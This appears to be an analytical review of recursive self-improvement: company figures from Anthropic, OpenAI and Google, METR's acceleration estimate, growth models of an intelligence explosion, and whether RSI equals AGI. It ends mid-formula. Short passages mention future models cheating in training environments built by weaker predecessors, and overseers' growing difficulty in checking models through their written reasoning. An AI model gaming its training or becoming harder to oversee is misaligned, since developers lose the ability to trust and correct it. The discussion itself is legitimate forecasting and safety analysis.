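Only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to turn a better method into a better frontier model. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have described how much of their AI development their own models now do, but they don't all mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and by that definition, the company writes, "We are not there yet". Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls RSI a major factor in the lab's recent progress, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models.

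All three companies already practise recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the loose sense. Claiming RSI in the strict sense requires evidence that each new model speeds up later improvement. Most of the published figures measure activity, such as how long agents run, or output, such as lines of code, and either can rise a great deal without the models getting better any faster.

### Code and judgement at Anthropic

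By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Engineers still set the goals and review the code, with help from an automated reviewer.

Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality. METR (2026) also says code output is hard to translate into research productivity. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research,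 because Anthropic would have been unlikely to assign anyone to the job for that long.

Staff estimates are also weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had objected to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

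A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model measures skill more directly. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs speed up far less. People also set the goal and the scoring method in advance, as they do in the searches over agent designs.

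Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to each of those points, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

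The 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because it is much easier to improve on a choice that turned out badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since both models faced the same moments. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

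√(0.51 · 0.49 / 129 + 0.64 · 0.36 / 129) ≈ 0.06

so the rise of 13 points is about twice its standard error. Claude's research judgement has probably improved, but from this test we can't tell how close it is to that of a good researcher.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

In July 2026 OpenAI released three models, Sol, Terra and Luna (the cheapest), and a score for progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol scored 57.9% on this "RSI Index" and the older GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up GPU kernels, improving training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. OpenAI lists scores for four tests, but the plain average in the table is not OpenAI's.

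| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| KernelGen | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.7 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Plain average of the four | 30.2 | 26.1 | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates the index, which is 10 to 16 points higher than the plain average. Luna also scores slightly above GPT-5.5 on the index, though it does worse on three of the four tests. The index must either weight debugging heavily or include tests that OpenAI hasn't listed. Outsiders can't repeat the internal tests, and nobody has shown what a given score implies for real research. A model that scored 100% might still be unable to run a research programme.

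Still, the 16-point gain is large and appears on all four listed tests. It is evidence that a newer model is better at parts of AI research. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three models reaches the company's own safety threshold, the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI also demonstrated Sol on a real job, post-training Luna from what the company called a fairly underspecified prompt, according to the news site The Decoder. The instructions covered choosing the training settings and GPUs, launching the scripts and checking the run. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Luna is a commercial product, so the task goes well beyond the tiny models of *PostTrainBench*. But Sol ran a process that OpenAI already had, and Luna is much worse at AI research than Sol (41.9% against 57.9%),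 so this isn't recursion in the strict sense, which requires the new model to be the better researcher.

### The research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI says it has reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

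OpenAI doesn't say what success rate counted as reaching the first goal, and its own data show that the intern needs close supervision. Over the preceding six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI published newer results in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

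According to the September post, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, a figure the press widely repeated. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, presents this as agents doing three days' work for each day a researcher works. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, the figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total.

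OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every type increased between January and August, particularly technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model.

These internal results also fall well short of forecasts from benchmarks. A common measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic cites METR's finding that this horizon doubles about every four months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of this trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times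 as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Some of the gap may arise because researchers give agents vaguer instructions than a benchmark does, or save the hardest problems for them. But agents would have to speed up research under those same conditions, so the internal figures are the better guide to what they contribute now.

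OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nonetheless expects rapid progress. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on the same day as OpenAI's figures and used it to call for an industry slowdown. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results, and thinks nobody is prepared for it. OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but Pachocki also wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards. Outsiders cannot check the forecast because it depends on unpublished results, but it is notable that the person directing the research wants it to go more slowly.

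The essay also discusses who will check the results once agents produce most of them. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki concedes that this is becoming less reliable, but hopes that an automated researcher will help solve alignment. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Huxiu, argues that this is circular, because people would be using a system they don't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. The objection is strongest where nobody can test an answer independently. An engineer can time a faster kernel proposed by an agent, but there may be no comparable test for a proposed way to make the agent's successor trustworthy.

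### Google's four Gemini models

Kavukcuoglu made these remarks in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November 2026. Google had released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited RSI with both the better quality and the faster releases. AI systems at Google help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug later models. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

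Four releases in five weeks is a weak measure of progress. The models belong to one family and balance speed and depth differently, so Google may have developed them side by side. A company can also release models faster by testing them less or dividing the same work into smaller steps. To support the claim, Google would need to estimate how quickly its models would have improved without AI help, and the press accounts of the interview contain no such estimate.

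Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. Allocating compute partly determines which ideas are tested, so this could be a larger step than writing code if the agents choose between research directions rather than only scheduling jobs that people have already approved.

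### Why eight times the code need not mean eight times the progress

Suppose a researcher needs ten working days to test one idea, with four spent writing the code, five running the experiments and one deciding what the results mean. If agents write the code eight times as fast, that step takes half a day and the whole cycle takes 6.5 days, so the researcher tests ideas 10 / 6.5 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the other six days would remain, and the speed-up could not exceed 10 / 6 ≈ 1.7.

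This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If coding takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding became eight times faster (s = 8), it would have to account for 57% of the original time for the whole process to become twice as fast. Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law and has already seen its effect, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

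Real researchers can write the code for their next experiment while the current one is running. With several agents, they can pursue many ideas at once, so the number of chips becomes the limit. If 100 experiments a month fully occupy a company's chips, writing eight times as much code won't let it run more. Progress then speeds up only if the experiments need less computing power or the researchers choose better ones.

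A softer version of this limit allows extra labour to make up for some of the missing compute. In a formula from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses,

progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If labour rose eightfold and compute stayed the same, progress would be 8^0.55 ≈ 3.1 times as fast. With the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff estimated, it would be 2.1 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and eight times the lines of code is surely less than eight times the labour, so even the softer limit leaves a large gap between code and progress.

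OpenAI's data suggest that compute is scarce. On 7 August, security concerns led the company to restrict work on its Astra model. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. Agents also need chips. According to OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months before July, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it continues to grow, the agents will take a noticeable amount of compute away from the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

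The November data fit this picture too. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. We would expect this if code were no longer the main constraint. It isn't proof, because researchers may be running larger or better experiments, which a count would miss.

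### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from outside the companies, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had access to internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for it but no payment.

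METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

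The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

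The acceleration isn't obvious from released models alone. Epoch AI, which created the original index, fitted the best models since September 2024 with a straight line that rises 14 points a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic uses internally are included. That makes sense if the strongest models help with research before their release, but it also means that outsiders can't check the most important data points.

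Much of the other evidence is also secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of what it had to leave out. Even the unredacted evidence is open to interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

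METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

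Anthropic's faster pace could be due to AI, more staff or more chips. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and some of the resulting progress is due to that compute.

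In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and compute doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, a little under half of the gain. With METR's factor of 1.9, AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if it accounts for 80% of the gain, and to about 1.45 times if it accounts for half.

Either figure would represent a second-order improvement, because AI would be speeding up AI research and not just producing more code. But both describe a single rise in speed over one year at one company. Research that runs 1.5 times as fast from now on would be very useful, but its pace would be constant. For the pace to keep rising, the next models would have to speed up research by more than these have, and METR's comparison of two periods is too short to show whether they will.

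## Whether an improvement loop speeds up or fades

Progress can slow even if each AI system helps build its successor, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### The returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this as a number, r, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

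Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times the last | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | Infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 months |
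| 1 | Same as the last | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady exponential growth, about 4,000-fold in a year |
| 0.5 | Twice the last | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8-fold growth after 7 months, 16-fold after 15 |

The 3.4 months in the top row is the sum 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + …, which equals 1 / (1 − 0.71). Some physical limit would stop a real process before then, but possibly only after enormous progress. A fading loop can also be fast at first. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

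### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

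Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole. They go above most of these figures because the data leave out new abilities and gains from fine-tuning and better harnesses, and they think each omission could account for up to a factor of two. However, researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, so for fixed hardware Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which includes all three cases in the table.

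The data also match the question imperfectly. The image-recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the loop depends on how much is needed to run a finished one. The researcher counts don't reflect ability, and the adjustments for missing gains and fixed hardware are largely guesses.

Newer estimates are also close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits r into two returns. The efficiency return measures growth in the research AI can do per chip on tasks it can already handle. The capability return measures how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Both must exceed 1 for the loop to speed up. If AI needed ever less compute but never learned to choose research directions, the rest of the work would have to wait for people to choose them. If it learned to do every task without becoming more efficient,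 the same chips would have to cover more work.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations that sample the uncertain inputs. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where this rate is lowest, compared with 85% of the fifth where it is highest. The 49% figure may be too high because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

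Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if

1 · E · 6.5 > 1, so E > 0.15

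where E is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 reflects how many points a gain in efficiency brings. A model one point better must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. That is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI probably did little for researchers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1), which is too little for the loop to keep accelerating by itself. The staff's estimate was for a different model, Mythos Preview, so the 9% is very rough. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

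### The time each cycle takes

The formula for r assumes that an improvement starts helping as soon as someone finds it. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that a real loop runs in cycles. An AI system has to design a change, test it and perhaps train a new model before the change can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time".

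Suppose no cycle can take less than a day. A year then has room for at most 365 cycles, and each adds a finite amount. The total may be huge, but it can't be infinite, however much each cycle adds. Singular growth, which heads towards infinity at a definite date, requires infinitely many cycles before that date, so the sum

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

of the generation times has to be finite. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their sum has no limit. If the sum is finite, the gains per cycle can be small and even shrinking, provided they add up to an unlimited total.

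With r = 2 and a first doubling of one month, the 21st doubling would take about 42 minutes. To keep that pace, agents would soon have to design, test and deploy a new system within minutes, then seconds. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also shortens training. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut training time to a third, and the remaining factor of ten could go towards a larger model. This can speed up the loop a good deal, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

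Between exponential and singular growth lies a class that earlier models mostly overlooked. If a system's ability A grows according to

dA/dt = A · log A

then it eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date. In continuous equations, this behaviour occurs only in a narrow band. With a minimum generation time, it is what happens whenever the gain per cycle grows faster than A itself. Suppose monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and continues to rise like this. Ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, and there would be no date at which it became infinite.

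Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It is exponential at human speed at first, then accelerates as automation shortens the improvement cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a faster rate, until it flattens near some limit. This could still be dangerous, since research that ran steadily at ten times today's speed would make a decade of progress each year.

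Measurements over a limited range cannot establish which course a loop will follow, because singular growth depends on how the loop behaves at every higher level of capability. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration but not proof, especially since r may fall later. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

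### Whether compute limits the loop

If the number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, extra AI researchers may eventually add little. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress would then slow down. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

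Y = [ ½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today, and ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above

2^(1/|ρ|)

times today's. Sceptics have borrowed a value of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to about six times. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times.

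Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two rather than many thousands, and they describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so researchers can run more experiments without more chips. Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because a maximum speed-up below ten seems implausible, and estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring gains equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

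The argument about cheaper experiments depends on small experiments predicting what happens in large models. They don't always: the method from Anthropic's automated researchers brought no clear gain at production scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the answer depends on this point. In their basic model, labour easily replaces compute. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, labour could hardly replace it. Davidson objects that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer nearly full-size experiments now than a decade ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

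Even a mild dependence on compute weakens the loop. In Greenblatt's formula, ρ is 0, so progress has no maximum speed, but labour is raised to the power 0.55. If compute stays fixed, this multiplies r by 0.55. An r measured while compute and labour were both growing would therefore have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

Compute need not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback through other fields of research and through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This suggests that a permanent shortage of compute is less likely, but these wider loops are slow. Ord notes that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making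 technology could take decades.

### Losses at each step

Doubling the number of AI researchers working at once may also less than double the pace of research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) observes that a second factory doubles output, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests.

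The loop's growth then depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If they only keep pace with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. AI teams have an advantage here because copies of a model can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as Anthropic found when its agents worked without separate directions.

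Nathan Lambert describes several such frictions in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Few researchers could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents, and people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

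A constant rate of friction doesn't make progress linear. Suppose each cycle would improve a system by 10%, but friction wastes three-tenths of the gain. The system still improves by 7% per cycle, so its ability doubles about every ten cycles instead of every seven, and growth remains exponential. For progress to become linear, the percentage gain has to keep falling, either because friction increases or because ideas get harder to find. Lambert gives reasons to expect this, such as the growing complexity of the models, but doesn't measure how fast it happens.

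### The ceiling on harness search

Searches over agent designs have much shorter cycles than loops that train frontier models, but probably a lower ceiling. Ord thinks a fixed agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off, because such fast loops change only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research.

Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks, fails 20% because of flaws in its harness, and fails 30% because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or judgement. A perfect harness would then solve 70%. If each successful rewrite removes a quarter of the remaining harness failures, the success rate rises from 50% to 55%, 59% and then 62%. An improver that removes half of them each time would take it to 60%, 65% and then 67.5%. The better improver gets close to 70% sooner but can't go beyond it, and near that point r falls towards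 zero.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Hyperagents generally levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and in the ignition test of AIDE² both editors ended with almost the same grade. Many of the gains, such as better file editing, can be made only once, and shortening the prompts soon leaves little to cut. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that a GPU kernel running at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

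But these searches may have stopped because their tasks became too easy or the proposer stopped producing new ideas, not because of the model. The limit set by a frozen model can also shift, since a harness can call the model more often, at a higher cost, or build up a library of solved problems. It could also train a second model to do part of the work, but then the search would no longer be limited to the harness.

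A new model raises the limit on how well an agent design can perform, so the search has more improvements to find. Progress might then come in bursts, with quick gains after each release followed by a wait for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more general form of these growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one component of a system until another component, which it is less able to improve, limits the whole system.

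### Experiments that would measure the returns

Researchers could measure r for agent design directly by recording how an agent's cost to reach a fixed result on held-out tasks falls as they spend more on the search. Suppose the agent needs $20 per task after $10,000 of searching. If another $10,000 brings this down to $10, r is 1 over that stretch. If the cost only falls to $14, r is about 0.5.

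Repeating the search separately with harder tasks and with a stronger model would help show what causes any levelling off. If only the stronger model leads to further gains, the model was probably the limit. Repeating the ignition test with more than three runs per agent could show how much extra research a better agent supplies.

For AI research as a whole, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a team can get before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that limit can rise with better coordination tools.

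A company could measure how much compute limits progress by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. They also want randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises research productivity, and data on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Ord would add the generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which companies could report without new experiments.

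## Whether recursive self-improvement should be equated with AGI

Growth models describe how fast AI research might proceed, but not what the resulting systems could do outside AI research. People still often treat the start of RSI and the arrival of AGI as a single event, partly because the two ideas developed together.

### How the two ideas became linked

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at everything, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". In this argument, the machine can improve on itself because it already has general ability, far more than AGI requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good was describing feedback in technological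 development, which doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code.

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the reverse order, in which a "seed AI" would start out fairly limited and improve itself until it was generally intelligent. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, recall that this seemed reasonable in 2003 because no method worked well. It looked as if people would first have to understand intelligence, and could then build a small, clean program to take over the hard work. They add that Yudkowsky's institute mainly discussed RSI to persuade sceptics that AI could go far beyond human ability. A commenter objects that the institute had planned to build a seed AI. Progress instead came from training huge networks that nobody understands well, and Soares and Bensinger think people may stumble into AGI before AI does much to improve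 itself.

Reference works disagree about whether RSI comes before or after AGI, but both orders treat the two as distinct. The encyclopedia article *Recursive Self-Improvement*, as it stood in early 2026, defined RSI as a process in which early AGI systems rewrite their own code and cause an intelligence explosion. That definition rules out RSI before AGI, so it excludes the Darwin Gödel Machine. A wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls RSI "an approach to Artificial General Intelligence", which places AGI after RSI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) leaves AGI out of the definition and describes RSI as an AI designing a better AI, which then designs a better one still.

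In 2026 RSI took over much of AGI's role in public debate. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic published its figures on AI-written code. OpenAI then wrote of "early signs" of RSI in its own systems, and Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it. A Chinese business article, TMTPost's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*, compares this to crying wolf, for years about AGI or superintelligence and now about RSI.

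One reason for the switch is probably that AGI is no longer a useful name for a distant goal. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Twenty years ago, the word "general" usefully distinguished these ideas from programs that only filtered spam or read postcodes. Today's models fit at least some of these ideas, so some serious people think AGI has arrived while others expect to wait a decade or more. RSI sounds more definite, but it also has several meanings.

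### Narrow and broad self-improvement

*The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, by Lermen, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the term. In the narrow sense, an AI rewrites the algorithm it thinks with, which Yudkowsky compared in 2008 to "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Such an AI might notice that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it. In the broad sense, AI does the work of AI researchers. It prepares data, adjusts settings, improves training environments and trains the next model. Lermen places OpenAI's plans in the broad category.

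The difference matters because today's models have no special insight into how they work. A model may detect that it loses track of long tasks but be unable to identify which of its billions of weights to change. Lermen considers a very fast takeoff likely if an AI has full self-understanding and quick feedback. Automated research has slower feedback, and each generation can go wrong in new ways, for example by cheating in training environments that a weaker generation built. Goals may also be easier to preserve in the narrow case, since an AI that knows how its preferences are stored could keep them when it rewrites itself. An AI that trains a successor faces the same alignment problem people do. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially.

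A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, makes a similar distinction. In "hard" RSI, an AI changes its own architecture but keeps all its memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, AIs replace human researchers, as GPT-5 would if it trained GPT-6 from scratch. One commenter sees a continuum, because Claude Code already writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code.

Agents that rewrite their harnesses don't fit either sense well. The Darwin Gödel Machine can read and edit all of its own source code, much as Yudkowsky imagined. But most of its intelligence is in a frozen language model, not in the code it can read and change. It also doesn't do the work of an AI laboratory.

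It is quite natural to equate recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense with AGI. An AI that understood its own mind well enough to redesign it would have to know a lot about how intelligence works, and it is hard to imagine such a system being good at only one thing. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has no built-in connection to AGI.

### What the definitions measure

Toner lists six definitions of AGI. OpenAI has described it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and the researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that efficiently learns skills outside its training data. A system could meet one definition and fail another. For example, a system that had practised every common office job during training might satisfy OpenAI's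 definition but fail Chollet's because it was slow to learn a new job.

All three nevertheless describe what one system can do. RSI describes how one version of a system leads to the next, as a formula from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, makes clear. They write a round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k); Φ(k) )

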